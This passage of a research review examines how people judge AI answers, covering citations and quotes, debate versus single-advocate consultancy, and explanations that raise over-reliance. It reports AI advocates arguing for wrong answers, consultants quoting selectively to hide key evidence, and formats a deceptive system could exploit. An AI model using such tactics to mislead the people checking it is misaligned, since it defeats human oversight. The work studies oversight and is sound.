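| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
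| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People were poor at detecting wrong answers throughout, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. People shown only the answer accepted more of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links raised the detection rate for wrong answers by 10 percentage points without lowering acceptance of right ones. Kim and colleagues do not report the apparent gain on right answers as significant, but the effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement in detection disappeared when an explanation accompanied the links.

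For accuracy alone, it might still make sense to add the explanation. When more than about 57% of the answers are right, people judge them more accurately with links and an explanation than with links alone, because they accept more of the right ones. But they also accept about nine more of every 100 wrong answers.

Of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers, 3 contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, 16.7% of those with a consistent one, and about 27% of those with no explanation. Contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the harm that a fluent explanation does, without helping much beyond that. The researchers did not plant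 the contradictions, however, so the three questions may have differed in other ways too. A system that learned to write consistent explanations for its mistakes would remove this clue.

### How seldom people check

Most of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants (189) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of those tasks, and no more often when the answer was wrong. In an earlier study by the same researchers, where 16 people talked through their decisions, the rate was 64%, another sign that thinking aloud makes people more careful.

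When people clicked on a link beside a wrong answer, they rejected the answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links. They also took about twice as long over the question, whether the answer was right or wrong. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the pages they could open were mostly accurate. Readers have to find the relevant line on the page, which may be hard.

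A citation can also reassure people who don't open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were small numerals that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them. Some participants got addresses from a search on the chatbot's answer, while others got addresses that the researchers had taken from other people's questions.

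Ding and colleagues found that citations increased trust, but five increased it no more than one. Irrelevant citations also increased trust, though less than relevant ones. In GopherCite's evaluation, by contrast, a random sentence persuaded almost nobody. This may be because people could see the irrelevant sentence, whereas the irrelevant web address was hidden behind a numeral. The tasks also differed, since Ding and colleagues asked for a general rating of trust rather than a judgment of the evidence.

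Participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, and they trusted those answers less. The researchers interpret this as people checking citations when they were already suspicious, but seeing the address could also have made them suspicious. Average trust was 7.55 when people had checked an irrelevant citation, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. The experiment did not record which answers were right, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced. But a careless or deceptive system could easily exploit a format in which a random web address raises trust.

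Labels on quotes might direct attention better. In Xu and colleagues' study, each participant worked once with plain quotes and once with quotes underlined in green, yellow or red according to how well they matched. People moved the mouse over each doubtful quote 3.24 times on average and over each well-matched one 0.86 times. The researchers also report a sixfold rise in mouse movements over citations, from 3.46 to 21.35 per person, but about 95% of the movements in the coloured version were over the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Movements over the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell from about 90 in total to 30. People also didn't open significantly more source documents with the coloured version.

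Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale with the coloured version, but nobody measured whether people caught more errors. If red underlines attract attention, readers may look less closely at text underlined in green, including any misleading quote that matches perfectly.

### Making the check faster

A more precise citation leaves the judge less to read. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model chooses its evidence before it writes. It copies relevant spans from the source documents, and a program drops any span it can't find in them. The model then sorts the spans into groups and writes one sentence from each group, so every sentence has its evidence attached.

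For answers to open-ended questions, an older method that cites whole sources gave readers an average of 2,153 tokens (words or parts of words) to check per sentence. The new method gave them 48 or 65, depending on the version. Slobodkin and colleagues report that this roughly halved the effort of fact-checking.

A reader can check a very short citation in seconds, but it may not be enough to show whether the sentence is true. According to an automatic test, the 48-token citations fully supported 89% of the sentences, compared with 50% for the whole-source method. But when the researchers trained a smaller model to do the same job, its citations averaged 21 tokens and supported only 53% of the sentences. In summaries of several documents, the whole-source method had the highest support score.

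Symbolic references offer similar precision for tables and other structured data. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method in which the model writes a reference to a table cell, such as the one holding a basketball player's points, and a program fills in the number. A reader who moves the mouse over the number sees which cell it came from. When the researchers instead searched the table for matching text, only 35% to 46% of the links pointed to the right cell, compared with more than 99% of SymGen's references, because the same number can appear in many cells.

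They then asked 60 people to decide whether summaries of basketball games agreed with the statistics. In the faulty summaries, one reference pointed to the wrong cell, whose value differed from the right one by no more than 2. Such an error is like a true quote attached to a false answer, because the number is in the table but belongs to something else. When the references were visible, people took 20% less time and were slightly more confident, and 83% agreed that the references made checking easier. But they were no better at finding the errors, even though the visible reference pointed to the wrong cell.

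The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference in detection. Each person judged four summaries, two of them with references, and about half the summaries were faulty, so there were only about 60 judgments of faulty summaries per format. The experiment does support a saving of time, which lets a judge check more answers but doesn't make each check more reliable.

### Choosing between a link, a passage and a quote

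None of these experiments compared links, passages and exact quotes by showing people the same wrong answers with each, so the evidence for choosing among them is indirect.

A link alone is the weakest option for a judge in a hurry. Most people won't open it, and seeing it may reassure them anyway. It is still worth including so that a judge who has doubts can check the whole source.

An exact quote works well for a claim that one sentence can settle, such as a date or a dose, when the judge already trusts the source. The interface should show the document's title beside the quote, since the title may be the only sign that the source is fiction. It should label the quote "These words appear in the source," which is accurate, rather than "verified," which could lead the judge to believe that the answer itself has been verified.

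A judge needs the surrounding passage when the meaning of a quote depends on it. In GopherCite's evaluation, a well-chosen paragraph convinced raters far more often than the best-matching sentence, though part of that gap must come from having a person choose the paragraph. A good compromise is to show the paragraph with the matched quote highlighted, so that a hurried judge can read the quote first and then the lines around it. Opening the passage inside the interface also helps, because most people don't click through to the source.

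Some claims have no quotable support. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". The evidence is a count across thousands of pages, so no sentence in any of them can confirm the claim. Claims that something never happened have the same problem, and the best a system can do may be to let an opponent search for a counterexample, as in debate. If the interface requires a quote for every answer, the system will supply one for these claims too, and the judge will see a quote marked as matching its source even though it can't settle the question.

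## Using verified quotes in debates over a text the judge has not read

A single advocate can quote a document accurately and still leave out the lines that would change the judge's mind. An opponent who has read the same document has a reason to quote those lines. Most tests of whether adding an opponent helps human judges use the QuALITY question set.

### Hiding the story from the judge

The experiments mostly use science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Few people have read these stories, and general knowledge helps little with an invented plot, so a judge who can't see the text has to rely on what the advocates tell her.

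In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed a debate format that later studies build on. They kept two of each question's four options, the right answer and the wrong answer that careful readers had found most tempting. Each debater had the whole story and argued for one answer. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The interface highlighted the quotes in yellow, so the judge knew they were verbatim, and listed them beside the debate in story order. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of a typical story per round.

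After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and then either stopped or asked for another round. Her score was the base-2 logarithm of her final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped after the first round with 50% on each answer scored −1. After one extra round, a judge who was 90% sure of the right answer scored about −0.20, and one who was 90% sure of the wrong answer scored about −3.37.

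For comparison, a consultant argued alone for one answer, which was correct in half the cases. The researchers doubled the consultant's limits to 1,500 characters, including 500 of quotation, so that the judge could see as much text per round as in a debate.

When a judge in a debate rejects the wrong answer, she also accepts the right one, so her accuracy equals both the rate at which she rejects wrong answers and the rate at which she accepts right ones. In consultancy the two rates can differ, and average accuracy doesn't show the difference. A trusting judge does well when the consultant is right and badly when the consultant is wrong.

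### Arguments that added nothing to quotes

The first experiments gave judges limited access to the story. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, 14 hired writers each argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters and backed the argument with one to three snippets from the story. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds to read the material they were given. This was either the story alone, the story with the snippets for both answers, or the story with both the snippets and the arguments.

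On about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. On the other questions, accuracy was also highest with snippets and lowest with the story alone. Judges were also faster with snippets, taking a median of 54 seconds per question, compared with 69 seconds with the story alone.

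Each additional snippet for an answer also raised the rate at which judges chose it, by 2.8 percentage points without arguments and by 4.2 with them. An advocate for a wrong answer might therefore gain just by quoting more often.

The writers had worked independently, so none of them pointed out flaws in the others' arguments. To fix this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose the better half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment and let them abstain.

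One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The debater defending the wrong answer used a genuine quote in which the ship worries about the passengers arriving "in a damaged condition", and claimed that demanding undamaged passengers was typical of bounty hunters. The opposing debater quoted another of the ship's lines, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

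That is what an opponent should contribute, but the debates did not raise accuracy overall. When the scoring favored abstaining only if a judge was less than 60% sure, judges with snippets alone were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With a larger penalty for wrong answers, the two groups were wrong almost equally often (13.7% and 13.3%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

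### One advocate or two

Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judges and recruited better advocates. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and the debaters, consultants and judges all came from the same pool. The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, as the advocate.

| Advocates | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round, out of 500 |
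|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 against GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

When the advocates were human, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). More quotation can't explain the gap, since the debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and the consultancies 5.8%. The researchers suggest that judges find a claim more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need less evidence than a consultant whom the judge has no reason to trust.

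Debates also took about a third fewer rounds, but debaters wrote more in each round, so judges read only about a tenth less text from the advocates.

A p-value of 0.04 is fairly weak evidence here. The calculation treats the sessions as independent, although the same people took part repeatedly and some sessions shared a story. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers did not develop the consultancy condition until June, when the mix of participants had changed. They ran partial checks for these problems, but did not randomly assign people and questions to the conditions from the start.

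Judges made about 25 mistakes in each of the two human conditions, debate and consultancy. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters could not respond to her reasoning. The most common problem in consultancy, present in 52% of mistakes, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

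GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans. This may be why adding a second copy of GPT-4 did not help judges.

### Persuasive AI advocates

Within a few months, using a stronger model and selecting among its arguments to some extent changed the result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate. A program marked each quote as verified or unverified. Sessions lasted three rounds, and each argument could be up to 150 words for a debater or 300 for a consultant.

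In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The researchers also used language models as judges and added baselines to show how much there was to gain.

| What the judge saw | Human accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model that could read the story got 92.5% right. Khan and colleagues did not test people who could read the story, but they cite an earlier figure of 89% for readers with no time limit, on similar questions that were filtered slightly less strictly. Judges could not see the same question twice, so the 60% figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, and the 28-point gain over it is approximate. The evidence that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy is firmer. This held both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001)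 and when they could ask questions during the session (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debates.

The researchers made their advocates more persuasive with best-of-N sampling. The advocate model writes, say, 16 versions of its next argument. A second model that can't see the story estimates how likely a judge is to side with each version, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Neither model is told which answer is right.

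The researchers measured persuasiveness by having 20 versions of the advocates debate one another before a model judge. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

Both sides in a debate gained from better arguments, but the side with the right answer gained more. The stronger debaters also used more verified quotes. Plausibly, persuading a judge who has not read the story takes good evidence, and the story usually contains more of it for the right answer. A consultant can pick the evidence that looks best, with no opponent to raise the rest.

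People's judgments fit the pattern, since they were less accurate after debates between two weaker sets of models than after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. But developers had trained these models to be honest, and the models sometimes conceded when defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues made concessions less common by choosing tempting wrong answers and rewriting the models' instructions. They doubt that the result would necessarily hold for a model willing to deceive.

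### What changed between the failures and the successes

Several features changed at once, including the condition that each study compared with debate.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | None | None |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | Judge decides | 3 |
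| Advocates | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly trained debaters, or GPT-4 | Models selected for persuasiveness |
| Main comparison | Both sides' quotes without arguments | Both sides' quotes without arguments | One advocate with quotes | One advocate with quotes |

More time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pilot judges in the single-turn study did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the two-turn debates didn't help even when judges had five minutes. Extra rounds don't seem decisive either. Adding rebuttals in the two-turn study brought no gain, and the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were most accurate after only one or two rounds. Human judges may need more rounds, since many of the mistakes in the 2023 debates came when the debate ended early.

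Quote checking probably explains little of the difference in results. Writers in the single-turn study chose their snippets by highlighting the story, so those quotes were also genuine. Judges in that study could also read each snippet in context, which judges could not do when the story was hidden.

Hiding the story probably matters, because it makes the advocates the judge's only source of information. Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which a model judge had the same information and ability as the advocates. On nine of ten question sets, the judge did worse than a model answering without a debate. The advocates' skill probably also matters, since accuracy was lower when weaker models argued. But nobody has varied access to the story while keeping the advocates, questions and judges the same.

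The difference shown in the last row of the table may explain much of the apparent conflict. For their control condition, the 2022 studies removed the arguments but kept the quotes chosen by both sides, while the later studies removed the opponent and the opponent's quotes. Judges may benefit from seeing each side's best evidence but gain little from the arguments around it. If so, the 2022 control group already had most of what makes debate useful.

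### What the quotes themselves contributed

The two hidden-text studies can't show how much quotes help human judges. Debaters and consultants could both use quotes, so debate's 10-point advantages over consultancy measure the effect of a second advocate. Neither study tested human judges without quotes, or with genuine quotes left unmarked.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge sessions in which advocates could use only arguments, only quotes, or both. In both debate and consultancy, it was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotes alone. Without quotes, an advocate for the wrong answer can invent a different story, and a judge who hasn't read the real one can't tell. It is more surprising that quotes alone did better than quotes with arguments, because this means the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

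The single-turn study found a similar order with people, who did best with snippets alone and slightly worse when arguments were added. The alien ship example illustrates one possible reason. The quote about a "damaged condition" doesn't support the bounty-hunter answer until someone explains it, while the quote about questioning and examining the passengers needs almost no explanation.

In the hidden-text debates, 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire said they mostly relied on quotes to decide. Such self-reports are weak evidence of what swayed the judges, but they suggest that a quotes-only test with human judges would be worth running. Khan and colleagues showed their human judges arguments along with the quotes because the combination is more natural to read.

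Removing the quotes is also different from removing only their verification. To measure what verification adds, a researcher could show judges the same debates with and without the verification marks, and include some forged quotes. The model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite instructions not to. It is unknown whether people judging a debate would do the same, and an opponent who has read the story might expose a forgery without a program's help.

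Judges can choose the wrong answer even when both sides use genuine quotes. When human judges did so in Khan and colleagues' debates, the advocate for the right answer had used the evidence poorly in 67% of cases, often by missing a line that would have settled the question. In 26% of cases, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes at all. A better search for relevant passages could fix the poor use of evidence, but it wouldn't make those answers easier to demonstrate with quotes.

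### When the only advocate is wrong

Consultants who argue for wrong answers are the harder test, because they can choose their evidence freely and no one contradicts them. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants with the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges' overall accuracy with consultants was 74%, so if half the consultants argued for the wrong answer, as the design intended, judges must have accepted the right answer about 88% of the time when a consultant argued for it.

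In debates, judges detected 84% of wrong answers and accepted 84% of right ones. Adding an opponent therefore raised detection by about 24 percentage points and lowered acceptance of right answers by about 4. These estimates are rough because only about 48 of the consultancies would have involved a wrong answer.

The result also depends heavily on making the consultant wrong half the time. If judges behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct in about 85% of consultancies and 84% of debates. The two formats would tie when about 86% of answers are right. Above that level, consultancy would give slightly more accurate judgments, but its judges would still accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers, compared with 16 in debate.

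GPT-4 was much easier to catch in 2023. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. It lied badly, and catching a lie gave a judge strong evidence that its answer was wrong, while an honest GPT-4 never made her as certain that its answer was right. Because the model is old, this result is weak evidence of how well people would detect a skilled AI advocate.

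Khan and colleagues found that human judges struggled when GPT-4-Turbo argued alone for the wrong answer. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to draw out the key evidence. Often they asked for it and the consultant quoted something else. They then could not tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence, and verification did not help because all the quotes were real.

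### Contested claims about COVID-19

People often have opinions about the claims they need to check, whereas they have no stake in the plot of an old science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true or false, such as one comparing home-made cloth masks with surgical ones. The AI advocates were copies of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and cited reference sources that the researchers supplied. Judges answered before and after each session, which had three rounds and took about 11 minutes.

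Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The small change in consultancy combines two large changes that mostly cancel out, which can be calculated from the results that Rahman and colleagues give for each combination of judge and consultant.

| Consultancy sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant right (218) | 62% | 84% |
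| Consultant wrong (230) | 61% | 37% |

Judges did much worse with a wrong consultant who gave citations than on their own, which is over-reliance even by Jain and colleagues' strict definition. Debate raised the share of wrong answers that judges caught from 37% to 70%, but judges accepted fewer right answers in debate than from a correct consultant. At these rates, consultancy would produce more correct judgments overall if the system were right more than about 70% of the time, though it would let through 63% of the errors.

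Judges' existing beliefs affected how easily a consultant could mislead them. After hearing a wrong consultant, mainstream judges were right only 29% of the time and sceptics 47%. Sceptics also benefited slightly less from a consultant who was right, so they may have given less weight to the AI. In debates, mainstream judges were right 71% of the time and sceptics 69%. Debate improved accuracy over consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

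Both formats included evidence, as in the QuALITY experiments. The study supports adding an opponent on contested questions, but it doesn't show how much the citations helped or whether judges would have noticed false ones.

### Debating without a hidden text

The most recent human experiment gave judges no privileged source. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true statement and a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. Each judge read only one debate, so judges could not learn the advocates' habits over several debates.

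Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The comparison is less clear because the two groups started ten points apart. On a two-way choice, judges who began below 50% could have improved just by changing their answers at random, though only up to 50%. The final gap between debate and consultancy is only nine points and could easily be due to chance, since each condition had fewer than 100 judges, as the percentages imply.

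The researchers also asked some judges about a related fact instead of the debated one, to see whether they had learned something about the subject. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was similar to the other judges' accuracy but not significantly better than guessing.

Judges' confidence was also less reliable when they had no source to draw on. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Carro and colleagues pooled judgments made after debates and used a higher threshold of 85% confidence. Only 28% of the judgments met it, and 75% of those were correct. The questions and judges also differed, so the missing quotes may not explain the gap. But with results like Carro and colleagues', someone who planned to send only the uncertain cases to an expert would have to send far more of them.

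## Adding an explanation to an AI recommendation

In experiments, adding an explanation to an AI recommendation has mostly left people's acceptance of wrong advice unchanged or increased it. An explanation gives the system's own reasons for the recommendation, as a paragraph of argument, highlighted words or a list of the factors that counted most. Most AI tools give one recommendation and have no opponent to argue against it. Designers often add explanations to these tools, hoping that people who read a bad reason will reject the advice.

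### An AI no better than the people it advises

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often, for good reasons or bad, would have raised their accuracy.

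Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people. After screening, about 100 completed each version of each task.

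One group worked without the AI. The others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage, and some of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighting on the phrases that had influenced the AI. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, all in the same tone.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. In all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations never improved accuracy significantly over showing just the recommendation and confidence.

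This average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there and learned to discount its advice. Participants were told after every question whether they had been right, which rarely happens to judges in ordinary use. The exception may also be due to the particular reviews used, since everyone saw the same eight wrong recommendations.

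Confidence was hard to improve on because it already showed where errors were likely. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 on which the AI was less confident contained seven of its eight errors, so a person who read only those 25 carefully would have had a chance to catch nearly all of them. But the researchers had adjusted the confidence figures to match the AI's real accuracy. A system that expressed high confidence in everything wouldn't show people where to look.

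In a pilot study, people who also saw highlighted evidence for the AI's second choice were less inclined to follow wrong recommendations than people who saw only the evidence for the recommended answer, but they gained less when the AI was right. Highlights chosen by a person did not improve decisions either, although 53% of participants found them useful on the beer reviews, compared with 38% for the AI's own highlights.

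### Why people accept badly explained advice

One account, given in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), is that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence. Careful thought takes effort, so they rely on a rule such as "this system knows what it is doing" instead of examining each reason. If this is right, adding an explanation can by itself make people more likely to accept a recommendation.

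The other account is that people could check the explanation but decide it is not worth the trouble. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes people as choosing between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking the AI's work. They weigh the effort of each strategy against what they expect to gain from it.

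A simple way to write this choice uses four quantities. Let V be the value of a correct answer to the judge, p the AI's accuracy, q her accuracy if she checks, and c the effort of checking, in the same units as V. Checking is worthwhile when

V(q − p) > c

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a judge who checks its answers is right 95% of the time. If she earns 1 cent for each correct answer, checking gains her 0.15 cents on average, and she will probably not bother. If she earns 50 cents, checking gains her 7.5 cents. But if the AI is right 94% of the time, checking gains her only half a cent, even at 50 cents per correct answer. A more accurate AI therefore gives people less reason to check, although each error they miss may do as much harm as before.

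Participants' comments in the Bansal experiment fit both accounts. In a sample of written responses, 138 people said they had used the explanations. Of these, 29 mentioned using them to skim the text faster, and only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

### Mazes that people could check at a glance

If the cost-benefit account is right, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

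In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often whether or not they saw the path. They could easily solve these mazes themselves, so the path saved them little work. In 25-by-25 mazes, the difference was still too small to be clear. In 50-by-50 mazes, where finding a route is laborious but following one is quick, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path.

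The form of the explanation also mattered. In the medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI gave the path in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the same path. The written path was no better than the bare suggestion at any maze size. It contained everything people needed to check the answer, but they had to trace each word on the maze themselves.

In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but the test had only 15 people with three wrong suggestions each. A program that can colour the illegal part of a path has already detected the error, so it could withhold the answer and the judge wouldn't need to check it.

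As predicted, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. In the final study, participants could give up part of their pay to receive an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

The written path did not make people accept more wrong exits, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation raises trust. But Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features known to affect trust, and participants practised with feedback and saw the AI make mistakes before the main test. The explanation was also a list of moves, without the fluency of an argument.

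Explanations written by language models do seem to make people accept more answers. Kim and colleagues saw this with ChatGPT's explanations of both right and wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people judged more answers correct when they saw a model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was very high with explanations that argued only for the answer and lowest with those that also gave its weaknesses.

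The two accounts are compatible. A fluent paragraph takes seconds to read but may take many minutes to check, so a judge who decides not to check it can rely only on the impression it makes.

### Asking people to decide first

Designers can also change when people see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt quick decisions and prompt people to think. In the first, people decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their decision. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

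The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave reasons for its suggested replacements. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to remove. The figures in the first column are estimates calculated from the other two columns.

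| | AI right (estimate) | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Explanation shown at once or with confidence | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Explanation with a forcing function | 67% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. But even with forcing functions, people given wrong advice did far worse than people given none, which is over-reliance even by the strict definition. Forcing functions also appeared to lower accuracy on questions where the AI was right, which explains why overall accuracy barely changed. If only 10% of the AI's suggestions were wrong and people behaved the same way, forcing functions would lower overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%, even though people would still catch more errors.

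The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is the best of them. User ratings were slightly lower with forcing functions, but not significantly so. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.72 with forcing functions and 3.91 without them, and willingness to use the system was 3.62 with them and 3.78 without. People found the systems with forcing functions significantly more complex. Participants who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

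The researchers also asked whether people who enjoy mental effort benefited more. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong. Both they and the other participants got better at identifying the ingredient to remove.

### Is it enough that a person could check?

Fok argues that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, a claim these experiments can test. Fok considers it largely irrelevant whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

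Fok sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation made verification possible. It did in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not beat either alone. In the remaining three, which include the reviews and logic questions from Bansal and colleagues, the pair beat either alone, but it also did so without explanations.

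The match is striking, but Fok classified the explanations after the results were public, and the classification involves judgment. The written path in the maze experiments makes verification possible, yet it didn't help. The meal experiment is a harder case. The AI overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which anyone could have noticed by comparing its list with the photograph. When the AI was wrong, only 8% of people who saw the explanation straight away chose correctly, compared with 49% of unaided people.

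Fok allows for differences like these by treating verifiability as a matter of degree. The experiments suggest that a check must be possible, that people must find it easy enough to carry out, and that something must prompt them to try.

### Pooled results across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

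A more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), also finds a deficit, of 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). It uses AI agents to find and code new studies with little human involvement. Its interval overlaps the earlier one, so the difference between the estimates is not good evidence that combinations have become less effective.

Neither figure isolates the effect of explanations. The split in Vaccaro and colleagues' results still matters here, because a weak judge is usually less accurate than the AI. In those experiments, people working with the AI did worse on average than the AI alone. There may be other reasons to keep a human judge, such as legal responsibility, but people should not assume that she makes decisions more accurate.

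### Spoken explanations and confident wording

A spoken explanation is harder to check than a written one because a listener cannot go back to an earlier sentence. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) tested both with more than 500 people, who decided whether to trust a system's answers to factual questions. The explanation was a paragraph of evidence, a single sentence of evidence or a summary sentence written by a person. Explanations helped people in both formats, but could also mislead them into accepting wrong answers. This is one of the five tasks in which Fok found that verification was possible, so people can accept wrong answers even when they could check the explanation.

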